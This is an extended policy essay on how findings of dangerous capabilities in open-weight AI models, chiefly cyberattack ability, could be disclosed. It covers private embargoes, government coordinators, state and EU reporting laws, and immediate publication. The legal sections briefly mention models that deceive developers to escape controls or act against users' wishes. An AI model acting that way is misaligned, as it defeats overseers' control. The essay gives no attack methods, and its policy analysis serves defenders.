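A model's ability to build attacks doesn't fit on this list, because it is not a defect that a later version of a product will correct. A separate numbering system could still help, because a shared number would let one warning cover GLM-5.3, its Flash version and any modified copies under other names, and let later testers add their results to the same record.

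The last step is a public advisory that explains the flaw and how to get the patch or limit the damage. CERT/CC shows the vendor and the finder a draft one or two weeks beforehand, and it publishes statements from vendors that disagree with it. This process would work almost unchanged for a dangerous capability, and a developer such as Z.ai could challenge a test before it was published.

The advice would be less specific. Because there is no patch for GLM-5.3's hacking ability, an advisory could only recommend steps such as installing existing patches sooner and taking old equipment off the internet. Security staff have heard this many times, so the advisory would have to explain what had become more urgent, perhaps with figures like the cost and time that Anthropic reported for GLM-5.3 Flash's Chrome attack.

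Project Zero also tried a middle course between silence and full disclosure. Tim Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor and product names, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. The practice remains in its current policy. For ordinary software, this helps attackers little, since knowing that an operating system contains an unspecified flaw doesn't reveal where it is. A similar notice about an open-weight model would help them more, because anyone who saw the model's name and the word "cyber" would know which file to download and what to try.

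### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

A finder who wants to privately report a problem with an AI model may struggle to work out where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and CISA. Some accept only security vulnerabilities, and others accept only incidents that have already caused harm. Their forms have between seven and 53 fields. Eight of the 12 share or coordinate reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same problem could affect the competitors' models.

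FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting form designed after consultation with 49 experts at 32 organisations. Reporters first say whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which they must take to the proper authorities instead. Their answers determine the later questions. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory.

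The FLARE-AI form produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. If the reporter names a particular model, the system adds the organisations connected with that model to the suggested recipients. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports.

FLARE-AI's design removes two of the obstacles to a capability warning. It accepts reports of hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm, so a finder doesn't have to describe a capability as a software flaw or wait for an attack. One submission can also reach both the developer and a security agency, so the finder doesn't have to choose between them.

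Most of FLARE-AI's recipients work on AI or collect reports about it. A browser maker or a water utility would probably get a warning only if CERT/CC or CISA passed it on. Sending a sensitive report to many recipients also makes a leak more likely, and some of the incident databases exist to publish what they receive. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a system for distributing reports could attract abuse without proper access controls. The AI developers they consulted were all North American or European, and so did not include the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models of 2026. Security researchers have tried prototypes, but nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster responses.

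### WannaCry: early notice and a patch were not enough

The US National Security Agency built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Windows file sharing. Press reports later said that the agency had used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that it might have lost control of the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On 12 May, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment.

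The NSA's private warning let Microsoft release a patch a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool and two months before the attack. Without that warning, every Windows computer with file sharing exposed would have been vulnerable when the tool became public.

WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, because many organisations had not installed the patch. It disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, although the health service's IT body had told them in March and April to install the patch. The attack slowed largely because Hutchins, who now criticises the shorter deadlines, found and registered a web address that acted as an off switch.

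The case involved one flaw, one vendor and one patch, which is about as favourable as possible. A capability such as GLM-5.3's could lead to attacks on many flaws in many products at once. Early notice would help vendors produce patches, but hospitals and other users would have to install far more of them. The case also shows how long a finder may wait when it benefits from keeping a flaw secret.

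### Spectre and Meltdown: who was missing from the list

In June 2017, Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors save time by working ahead on instructions they may not need, and the flaws let one program use traces of that work to read another program's data. Chip makers, operating-system developers, browser makers and cloud companies all had to make changes to protect people. They agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, about seven months after the first report and far beyond Project Zero's usual deadline. Silvanovich still cites the case as one of the team's rare exceptions.

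Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux kernel and began to guess the reason, so the companies published on 3 January. The embargo had lasted for most of the planned period, which shows that a large group can keep a difficult secret for months if its members have a strong reason to.

The group that knew about the processor flaws early had left out some important organizations. Intel told some large customers, reportedly including Chinese companies, but did not tell US government cyber responders before the news broke. It later told Congress that it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws. CERT/CC had no advance notice either. Its first advisory said the only complete remedy was to replace the processor, and it soon changed this to installing updates. Several smaller cloud companies also had to start protecting their customers on the day the flaws became public.

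Commercial relationships had largely determined who knew. Z.ai's choice of testing partners for GLM-5.3 suggests the same could easily happen with a model. A list of recipients chosen for what they can do, and agreed before anyone finds a dangerous capability, would be less likely to leave out a responder by oversight.

### A call list for cyber

Browser and operating system makers, such as Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, would be among the first to hear about a new cyber capability. They have the staff to run the model on their own code and the means to send patches to billions of devices. Makers of drivers and network equipment should hear at about the same time, because Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find exploitable flaws in both.

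Open-source maintainers need the same notice but often have much less help. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used cURL program, received 45 reports from Anthropic's Project Glasswing and found that 19 of the 34 he had checked were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. A capability warning would probably be more useful as a single message about the model, with an offer of checked findings later, than as a large batch of reports.

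Cloud companies should be told about a flaw before the patch comes out, since attackers can now learn of a flaw from its patch almost immediately. These companies can update very large numbers of machines centrally and block some attacks while customers update their own systems.

There are too many hospitals, banks and power companies for a finder to call each one. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, which circulates warnings about threats to its members. These centres commonly mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels for how widely recipients may share the information. A centre could tell its members how strong the capability is and what precautions to take, without revealing the elicitation method. Members cannot repair the software, so they would need the warning later than the vendors but early enough to plan extra staff and repairs.

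The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, could ask its members to test their own models for the same ability. *Coordinated Disclosure* names the forum as one of the organisations that could develop a common language for capability reports. But its founders compete with the developers of open-weight models, so it would be a poor judge of whether a rival's model deserved a warning. In biology, DNA synthesis companies would be among the equivalents of the software vendors.

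Warning more organizations leaves fewer of them unprepared but makes a leak more likely. The Aspen Digital paper considers a related question, who should get early access to powerful closed models. It argues that no single company can see all the technology on which critical infrastructure depends, and that the criteria for access should be public even when the technical details are not. Its authors work for a company that would like such access, but the point applies equally to warnings. If the criteria for who gets warned were public, a regional hospital network could find out before an emergency whether anyone planned to call it.

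## The case for telling governments first

A finder working through that call list would still have to guess who was missing from it. People who favour telling governments first want the finder to make a single report to an official whose job is to work out who else needs to know.

The main argument for telling governments first is that a government can see more of the problem than anyone else. A browser maker or a hospital group knows its own systems but is unlikely to notice that the same model also threatens water pumps. Agencies also hold classified information. If intelligence officers already know that a criminal group is looking for a way into hospital systems, they can recognize that a free model able to build one is an emergency, while a university laboratory could not make that connection.

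Governments also have powers that a private coordinator lacks. They can order companies to act, warn allies through existing intelligence partnerships, and watch for foreign groups trying to use the capability. A utility will probably read a warning from its regulator even if it would ignore one from a stranger.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that unless developers have to report capabilities, someone could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Once the weights are public, officials can download and test the model themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But there are too many open-weight models to test them all thoroughly, so officials need people to tell them where to look.

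The argument is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A health agency can pay for vaccines and change the rules for DNA orders, which no company can do alone. In cybersecurity, Google and Microsoft can update more computers in a day than any agency can, so a government that heard first would have to call them almost immediately.

### One office to receive every report

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and four colleagues, proposes a detailed version of this idea for the United States. Dual-use capabilities here are those that could cause serious harm but may also help defenders. The plan would legally require developers of the most advanced models to report such capabilities, with penalties for missing or inaccurate reports. Outside researchers could report voluntarily, and employees could bypass their employer to report, with legal protection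 against retaliation.

All the reports would go to one government office, the coordinator, which would sort them and send them to the agencies that could act. A finder who didn't know whom to call would have an obvious place to go, and a company would deal with one office and one form instead of many. The US government already runs similar offices for reports of suspicious financial transactions and chemical spills.

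The coordinator's staff would first check what kind of threat a report described, since sending a biology result to a cyber agency would waste time, and then decide how urgent it was. O'Brien and colleagues suggest copying a system CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts them by what the recipient should do, such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". They prefer this to a numerical severity score, which can be subjective and may not show how widespread a flaw is. Officials could still disagree about categories. One might call a capability "high" if it could be expected to cause ten deaths, and another only if it could cause a thousand, so they would first have to agree roughly what each label means.

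Each type of threat would have a lead agency, which would run a standing group of other agencies, companies and outside experts. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively assign biological weapons to the Department of Health and Human Services, chemical weapons to Homeland Security, nuclear weapons to the National Nuclear Security Administration and cyberattacks to CISA. No existing agency is an obvious choice to lead on models that act on their own against their users' wishes, so the coordinator would handle that threat itself. The President and the National Security Council would hear about any threat that could kill hundreds of people.

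Developers would also receive information in return. Agencies could ask a developer to use its model to help them find flaws in critical systems, and other companies could check whether their models had the same ability. Developers would keep response plans ready and publish how quickly they answer outside researchers, because a researcher who expects no answer is more likely to post the finding online.

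Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) turned the plan into a short memo to Congress, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. O'Brien and colleagues had left open which agency should host the coordinator. The memo proposes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, because it was already receiving some reports from AI developers. The office would cost about $8 million a year, enough for 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

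Reporting would be compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Kraprayoon and colleagues would let officials lower that threshold if, for example, new software drew dangerous behaviour out of models already released. That provision fits the problem with open weights well, but the duty to report would still fall on the developer, who might have no connection with the people who discovered the behaviour.

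### What has changed since 2024

The federal duty that both plans hoped to strengthen no longer exists. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government before training a model above the 10^26 threshold and to share what their testers found about biological, cyber and self-replication risks. That requirement ended when the order was reversed in January 2025. Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned that a new administration might reverse it, and as a fallback they proposed voluntary contracts setting out how agencies could use what a company told them.

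The most recent federal clearinghouse covers only software vulnerabilities, not reports about what a model can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, directs the Treasury to form it with voluntary participation.

Other parts of the plan have fared better. CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, now tests open-weight models without depending on their developers, which is close to what O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to pay for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives a standard format for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities so that outsiders can see how a developer reached its conclusions. California has adopted the plan's proposed protection for employees who report dangers.

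Companies' voluntary promises are weaker. Google DeepMind says that if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it will "aim to share" relevant information with government authorities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave this commitment half marks because words such as "may" and "aim to" leave the company free to say nothing.

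### Following one finding through the scheme

Suppose a university group discovers that a foreign company's popular open-weight model can build working attacks on a web browser. The group has no legal duty to report this, but it fills in the coordinator's form with the model's name and version, the tests it ran, the results, and how sensitive it thinks the results are.

The coordinator classifies the report as cyber and sends it to CISA's group. Government testers download the model and try to repeat the result. They might get it wrong the first time, as Japan's AI Safety Institute did with GLM-5.3, so one failed attempt shouldn't end the testing. If the testers confirm the result, CISA contacts the browser makers and gives them the details they need to look for the same flaws. The Treasury and the Department of Energy tell banks and power companies to expect an urgent update, without explaining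 how to get the model to build the attack. Other officials warn allied governments, and CISA publishes an advisory once patches are available.

O'Brien and colleagues give an example that goes much better. A developer discovers a similar ability halfway through training, secures the weights and lets agencies use the model to repair critical infrastructure. When a hostile country builds an equivalent model a year later, it achieves almost nothing with it. In the university's case, the weights are already public and an attacker could have run the same tests on the same day, so the government might have weeks instead of a year to make repairs.

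The coordinator would also have to decide when to tell the developer. The developer could stop downloads and might know of other risks, but it could leak the finding or be required to share it with its own government before the browser makers had finished.

For this finding, the university could have saved some time by emailing the browser makers itself. The scheme would help more with reaching the thousands of organisations that have to install the patch, most of which the university has never heard of.

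### What the law already requires

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to report dangerous abilities before anyone was harmed, but most laws that now require reports to a government require them only after an incident.

| Rule | What a developer or manufacturer must report | Deadline and recipient | Does a capability alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
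| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same incidents | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services; 24 hours, as in California, if danger is imminent | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office | No |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Serious incidents, and changes that undermine an earlier risk assessment | 2 to 15 days for incidents, to the AI Office; 5 working days after updating a risk report | Sometimes |
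| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting; severe security incidents | 24 hours for a first warning, to a national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | No, but anyone may send a voluntary notice |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth does not, but it covers a model that has deceived its developer to get around controls, not what someone could do with the model.

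The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow for cyberattacks, which count only if the model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed a model through an attack on a hospital network, even enormous damage might not qualify. The definition is broader for biological weapons, where expert-level help from a model is enough even if a human is in charge.

SB 53 does require disclosure of some capabilities before they cause harm. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. The government and the public see the summary at the same time, so it gives defenders no head start. If outsiders discovered a dangerous capability six months after release, the developer would not have to publish another summary. Z.ai would probably be exempt because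 its 2025 revenue was far below $500 million.

California's SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, and it counts letting others copy or modify a model as releasing it. Developers of smaller models may report incidents but don't have to. The legislature acknowledged that less advanced models might one day pose serious risks and need further legislation. The law's definition of a developer isn't limited to American companies, though California would find it much harder to fine a company in Beijing than one in San Francisco.

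The first version of New York's law came closer to covering capabilities. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original trigger included an event suggesting that a model "could cause" critical harm. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses California's list of incidents instead. The amended act applies to any sufficiently large model that someone develops, releases or operates even partly in New York, which could include a foreign open-weight model. Large developers must also give the state the names of three people it can contact, which would be useful in an emergency if foreign developers comply.

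Neither state has created a clearinghouse in O'Brien's sense. California's officials may pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies, and New York's may pass them to other government bodies, but neither law provides for sending them to browser makers or hospitals. Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests, which protects sensitive details but makes it harder to find out whether officials acted on them.

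The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross that line. This gives officials early notice that a powerful model exists, but little information about what it can do. The incident rule still depends on harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An open licence exempts developers from some paperwork unless the model has systemic risk. Foreign companies that offer their models in the EU have the same duties.

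The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a capability warning. Signatories must update their risk report if they have good reason to think their earlier justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. New tools or more computing power at run time can be such a reason. A signatory that learned its released model could build browser attacks would therefore probably have to tell the AI Office, even if nobody had used the ability. Developers that don't sign can meet the Act's requirements in other ways.

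The Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began in September 2026, covers makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever they are based. In the browser example, the browser maker would have to report a flaw once it learned that attackers were exploiting it. The act is a law about products and is not well suited to published weights, and much non-commercial open-source software falls outside it. But it also lets anyone voluntarily report cyber threats that could affect a product, so the university could warn a national response team about the model this way.

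All the compulsory duties fall on the company that made the model or the product. None of these rules required Anthropic to tell a government what it found in GLM-5.3, and they would not require a university to report such a finding either. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, because the people who find dangerous capabilities after release are often outsiders.

### Leaks and delays

AI companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they feared losing trade secrets through poor government security. A database of dangerous capabilities would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. O'Brien and colleagues would limit each report to what the coordinator needs and leave out the model's architecture, training data and fine-tuning methods. That would protect companies, but testers often bring out hidden abilities in open-weight models by fine-tuning them. Without the method, a government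 laboratory might fail to repeat the result and wrongly dismiss it. A better rule would keep the method out of the first report and let one testing team request it.

Sharing a report with many agencies also makes a leak more likely. The tentative list for the biological group has eleven offices and advisory bodies besides the lead agency. They would not all need the same details, and most could prepare without knowing which prompts or tools the finder used.

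Every transfer between offices also takes time. Two security companies had tested GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release, while California allows 15 days for most incident reports. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the coordinator is meant as a minimum, and that companies and researchers should remain free to contact agencies and each other directly. That is a good answer for finders who know whom to call. A rule requiring the coordinator to pass on urgent reports within a day or two, even if testers were still checking them, would be safer still.

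### Governments that keep the finding for themselves

A government that hears about a capability first might use it before warning anyone. The NSA reportedly did this for years with EternalBlue. The same government has both spies who want to break into foreign computers and agencies that want to protect domestic ones.

The problem extends beyond the United States. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and critics worry that Chinese intelligence agencies can use those reports before users have a patch. If governments everywhere insisted on being told first, several intelligence services might learn of the same capability before the people it threatened.

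With released weights, no government can keep the capability to itself, because everyone else already has the model. A government could still stay silent while its own hackers used the model to find flaws, and the silence would be hard to detect. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it, and Kraprayoon and colleagues list this process among the existing mechanisms a warning system could draw on. But the process lets officials keep a flaw secret when they think the intelligence is valuable enough.

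O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the government could signal that it won't turn a capability against others, and they compare this to the annual reports countries make under the Biological Weapons Convention. Such a promise is difficult to check, and their plan sets no deadline for the coordinator to warn private defenders or the public. A fixed deadline, after which the finder keeps the right to publish as under CERT/CC's rules, would do more to prevent hoarding than a promise.

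### Warnings as politics

Officials might also exaggerate the danger of a foreign model, or play down that of a domestic one, to help their own industry. Kraprayoon and colleagues' choice of the Bureau of Industry and Security makes this worry more serious, because the bureau put Z.ai on its list of companies subject to trade restrictions in January 2025. Many people outside the United States would doubt even an accurate warning from the bureau about Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

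O'Brien and colleagues say the coordinator must be impartial, with funding and staff that protect its impartiality. That is hard to guarantee when a new president can cancel the system, as happened with Biden's reporting rules. Publishing the test settings and having other countries' institutes repeat the work would let outsiders check the results. This worked reasonably well for GLM-5.3, since Z.ai, CAISI and Japan's institute eventually reported similar scores. But Z.ai had been advertising the capability, and officials' credibility would be under much more strain if a developer denied having built a dangerous model.

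Both plans include a non-governmental coordinator as a fallback, perhaps at MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, or at Carnegie Mellon, which hosts CERT/CC. Such a coordinator might not need new legislation and could probably hire faster. Foreign developers might also trust it more. But it would have less access to classified threat information and no power to order anyone to act, so it would still have to contact the government about the most serious findings.

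## The case for publishing the finding at once

If a finder calls software makers or a government office first, almost everyone else has to wait. The finder could instead publish that a model has a dangerous capability as soon as they are reasonably sure of it, so that browser makers, hospitals and volunteer programmers all hear on the same day. The argument for doing this comes largely from an old dispute about software flaws.

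The case for publishing at once starts from the premise that attackers already have the weights, sometimes with the safeguards removed. CBS News reported that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests. But many of those are probably too weak to be dangerous, and attackers can have a model without knowing what it can do. A criminal who has never tried a model on browser flaws knows no more about that ability than a maintainer who hasn't tried it either.

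There are also too many defenders to brief privately. A finder can phone a handful of browser makers, but no mailing list covers everyone who runs the kinds of computers that WannaCry infected. The steps most of them can take, such as installing an existing patch, require no secret information.

Private lists also favour people with connections. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) that CERT, the forerunner of CERT/CC, gave vendors 45 days to fix a flaw but told its paying subscribers immediately. Large companies would probably benefit most from private warnings about AI models too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly thinks that limiting access to the models themselves may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

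Officials may also decide to say nothing. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site summarising an Axios report of July 2026, the National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office had considered an advisory about threats from Chinese AI labs. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped it, along with several proposed restrictions. The account relies on unnamed sources and doesn't include what the advisory would have contained. But it suggests that someone who reports a finding only to the government can't count on the public ever hearing about it.

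### The full-disclosure movement

Full disclosure means publishing everything about a security flaw, including enough detail for readers to reproduce it. Schneier traced the practice to frustration with private reporting. Researchers sent flaws to CERT, which checked them, alerted the vendor and published only when a fix was ready. Vendors lost nothing while a flaw stayed secret, so many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened or smeared the researchers who found them.

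In a 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Bruce Schneier argued that software companies tend to treat a flaw as a public relations problem because it hurts their customers much more than it hurts them. A private report creates no such problem, so it gives the company little reason to fix the flaw. Researchers then tried announcing that a flaw existed without giving the details, but companies called these flaws "theoretical" and ignored them until somebody built an attack. In his account, companies began fixing flaws reliably only after researchers published the full details.

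Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing the details of software flaws "information anarchy" in October 2001. He pointed to Code Red, Nimda and three other malicious programs that people had written after researchers showed how the underlying flaws worked. Defenders of full disclosure replied that Culp assumed researchers always found flaws first, when attackers had sometimes known about them for months or years.

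Schneier described the dispute using a graph of danger over time. Danger rises as more people learn of a flaw, jumps when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it, and falls as users install the patch, though never to zero. Both sides wanted to minimize the total danger, which is the area under the curve. Culp's side hoped to do this by slowing the spread of knowledge, and Schneier's side by getting the patch released sooner.

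The compromise was to give the vendor a head start and then publish regardless. Schneier wanted researchers to promise to publish in a few weeks, and then do it. He also thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. By 2007 most researchers gave vendors a head start, but he argued that this worked only because vendors knew full disclosure would follow if they did nothing. The deadlines set by CERT/CC and Project Zero rely on the same threat.

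The argument over publishing flaws never quite ended. Marcus Ranum, another security expert, thought that many of the people publishing them were making things worse. In *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits* (2007), a post on a Microsoft blog, a company employee agreed with him on this but thought that Ranum and Schneier were both partly wrong.

The movement's best argument, that publication puts pressure on the vendor, is weaker for released weights because no vendor can patch the copies already downloaded. Publicity might still influence what a developer does next. Z.ai published no cyber results with GLM-5.2, but it did with GLM-5.3, after CAISI and others had tested GLM-5.2. This is consistent with outside publication making developers more forthcoming, but Z.ai also had a commercial reason to advertise a strong score.

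Schneier's graph also looks different for an open-weight model. A browser flaw becomes much more dangerous when someone turns it into a tool, but the model is already a tool. If its capability is easy to elicit, most of the danger begins on the day of release, and a notice three weeks later adds little to it. If the capability is hard to elicit, the sharp rise in danger hasn't happened yet, and a careless notice could help cause it.

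### The July 2026 letter on open weights

Supporters of open models say that openness helps defenders. Their most prominent statement of this is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, when parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune that day, counted 25 signatories. There were 77 within a few days and more than 270 by 3 August.

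The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue against banning open weights because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need comparably strong models. They also argue that open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses.

The letter doesn't discuss warnings, but its reasoning supports early publication. If many teams are to use a model to search their own code, they have to know that the model is good at it. Hugging Face's use of an open model after the July break-in shows that defenders do benefit from such models.

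The claim is weaker on fixing flaws than on finding them. Finding flaws has become much easier, but Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported by early November. The letter also treats weaknesses in the models themselves as fixable by the community, but attackers don't have to install the safer version.

Many of the signatories have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every model that needs its chips. Three days after the letter, Nvidia and more than 25 other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run models, and Hugging Face hosts the files. Google and OpenAI signed although they sell mostly closed models. Mozilla's signature is harder to explain by profit,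 because Mozilla has to defend its Firefox browser against attacks that use open models, though it has also long supported open-source software.

Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, did not sign the letter. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and he wanted to settle the matter through mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release.

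In 2001 Schneier complained about companies that publicised flaws to sell their own products, but he added that a selfish motive doesn't make the information bad. The same is true of a notice about a rival's model, provided that readers can see how the finder ran the tests and who paid for them.

### What a first notice can contain

People have announced security findings without the details before. At the Black Hat conference in 2006, two researchers showed a video in which they took over an Apple laptop in less than a minute. Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, recommended an essay that called this practice "faux disclosure" because the pair had announced a flaw without really disclosing it.

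Schneier's history suggests that a company can easily dismiss such an announcement. A finding about an open-weight model is harder to deny, since anyone with the hardware can run the model on a public test such as ExploitBench. The finder can therefore withhold its own prompts and software and still make a claim that others can check. This works less well in biology, where testers keep their most sensitive questions private and readers would largely have to trust the finder.

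CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a good template for most of a notice. It compares the model with named models and gives their release dates, which shows that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. It gives a margin of error for each score and uses the word "probably" where the evidence is uncertain. CAISI first checked its settings by reproducing results that Z.ai had published on two tests of science and mathematics. Any quick notice should include a check like this, because a badly configured test can make a dangerous model look harmless, as Japan's AI Safety Institute discovered with GLM-5.3.

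CAISI's executive summary has no advice for defenders, but Anthropic advised them to install patches faster when it studied how well its models could turn published patches into attacks. In that study, Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, each giving an ordinary user full control. A network operator can follow Anthropic's advice without learning how the researchers prompted the model.

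A notice about an open-weight model could combine these elements in less than a page. The laboratory, models and figures in this example are imaginary.

> Northfield Security Laboratory published this notice on 12 May and will update it on 26 May. Heron 2, an open-weight model released on 20 April, can turn some known browser flaws into working attacks with little human help. It succeeded on 9 of the 40 flaws we tried, all of which already have patches, and each success cost us less than $50 in computing. The previous version, Heron 1, succeeded on one of the same flaws, and Kestrel 5, a closed model released last November, succeeded on 11. Our sample is small, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%. No other laboratory has repeated the tests yet. The model may have memorised published material about some of these flaws. We have not tested whether it can find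 new flaws, and a more skilled team might get better results. We know of no real attack that has used Heron 2. We recommend installing browser updates within two days instead of waiting for a monthly round, replacing browsers that no longer receive updates, and keeping computers that can't be updated off the public internet. We are not publishing our prompts or software. Northfield sells no AI models and paid for this work itself.

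A hospital's security team could use this notice the same afternoon. The comparison with Heron 1 shows why the advice has become more urgent, and because the notice gives the date of the next update, readers know when to come back for corrections.

An attacker could also use the published finding, because it names a model worth downloading and a kind of target worth trying. If the laboratory hid the target by writing only that Heron 2 has "advanced cyber capabilities", an attacker would still know which model to download, but a security team would have no reason to update browsers before anything else. Since all 40 flaws already have patches, naming the target seems worth the risk. Naming it would be much harder to justify if Heron 2 had attacked flaws that nobody had fixed.

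A quick notice can also be wrong. Schneier opposed publishing flaws without real evidence, because that mainly spreads fear. A security team that cancels a week of other work for a false alarm may ignore the next notice. The notice's paragraph on uncertainty helps only if people read it, and headlines would probably leave it out.

### How soon would others have found it?

Publishing at once makes most sense when outsiders would soon find the capability anyway. Axios reported the two companies' tests of GLM-5.2 nine days after the model's release. Suppose a finder had noticed the same ability on release day and followed CERT/CC's usual 45-day embargo. The ability would have become public with 36 days left, so the people on the private list would have had at most nine days' head start, while everyone else went without warning. In nine days, a browser maker could start searching its own code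 but couldn't repair much.

The two companies work in security and had good reason to test the model quickly, so their speed doesn't prove that criminals were as fast. But they also published their findings, and after that criminals could learn of the capability without having looked for it themselves.

The case for immediate publication is much weaker when a capability is obscure and the defence is slow. Suppose a well-funded team spends months on further training and finds that an open-weight model can then give serious help with a biological weapon. Few other groups would have tried this. A hostile government or a rich terrorist group would learn where to spend its money from a notice that named the model and the field. Amodei worries that a capable enough model could let people quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon, while defending against one would take years even in the best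 case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. He was arguing for testing before release, but the same imbalance makes it risky to announce a biological finding.

The other arguments for publishing are also weaker here. There are far fewer DNA synthesis companies and health agencies than organisations that run web browsers, so a finder could realistically call the important ones. Members of the public can't protect themselves from a virus by installing a patch. The worry about insiders remains, since officials could still fail to act on the report.

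Some cyber findings belong in the same category. In 2001 Schneier himself opposed publishing flaws in systems, such as air traffic control, that nobody can easily fix and whose failure would cause serious harm. Much the same applies to a finding that a model is unusually good at attacking power station equipment, which operators may take years to replace.

The finder can only estimate how long others would need to find the capability. One simple check is to ask a competent colleague who doesn't know the result to spend a few days looking for dangerous abilities in the model. If the colleague finds the capability in an afternoon, other people probably have too, and there is little to gain by waiting. If the colleague finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that others would need a long time, because a determined attacker may have more time, money and skill. Even then, the finder should set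 a date to check again, since methods for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving.

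## The case for keeping details to vetted people

For an obscure biological finding, some specialists would tell the public that a problem exists but give the working details only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. Unlike a 90-day embargo, this restriction could last for decades.

Supporters of keeping details to vetted people hold this view partly because very few people seem to be looking for ways to cause a biological disaster. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He thinks the number of people really trying to misuse biotechnology "may be very close to zero". Criminals probe computer networks every day, so some of them may already know about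 a newly published software flaw, but a would-be biological attacker may have nobody to learn from except the people who publish warnings. Diggans's figure could also suggest that publishing is fairly safe because hardly anyone would act on it, although it counts only the orders that Twist noticed.

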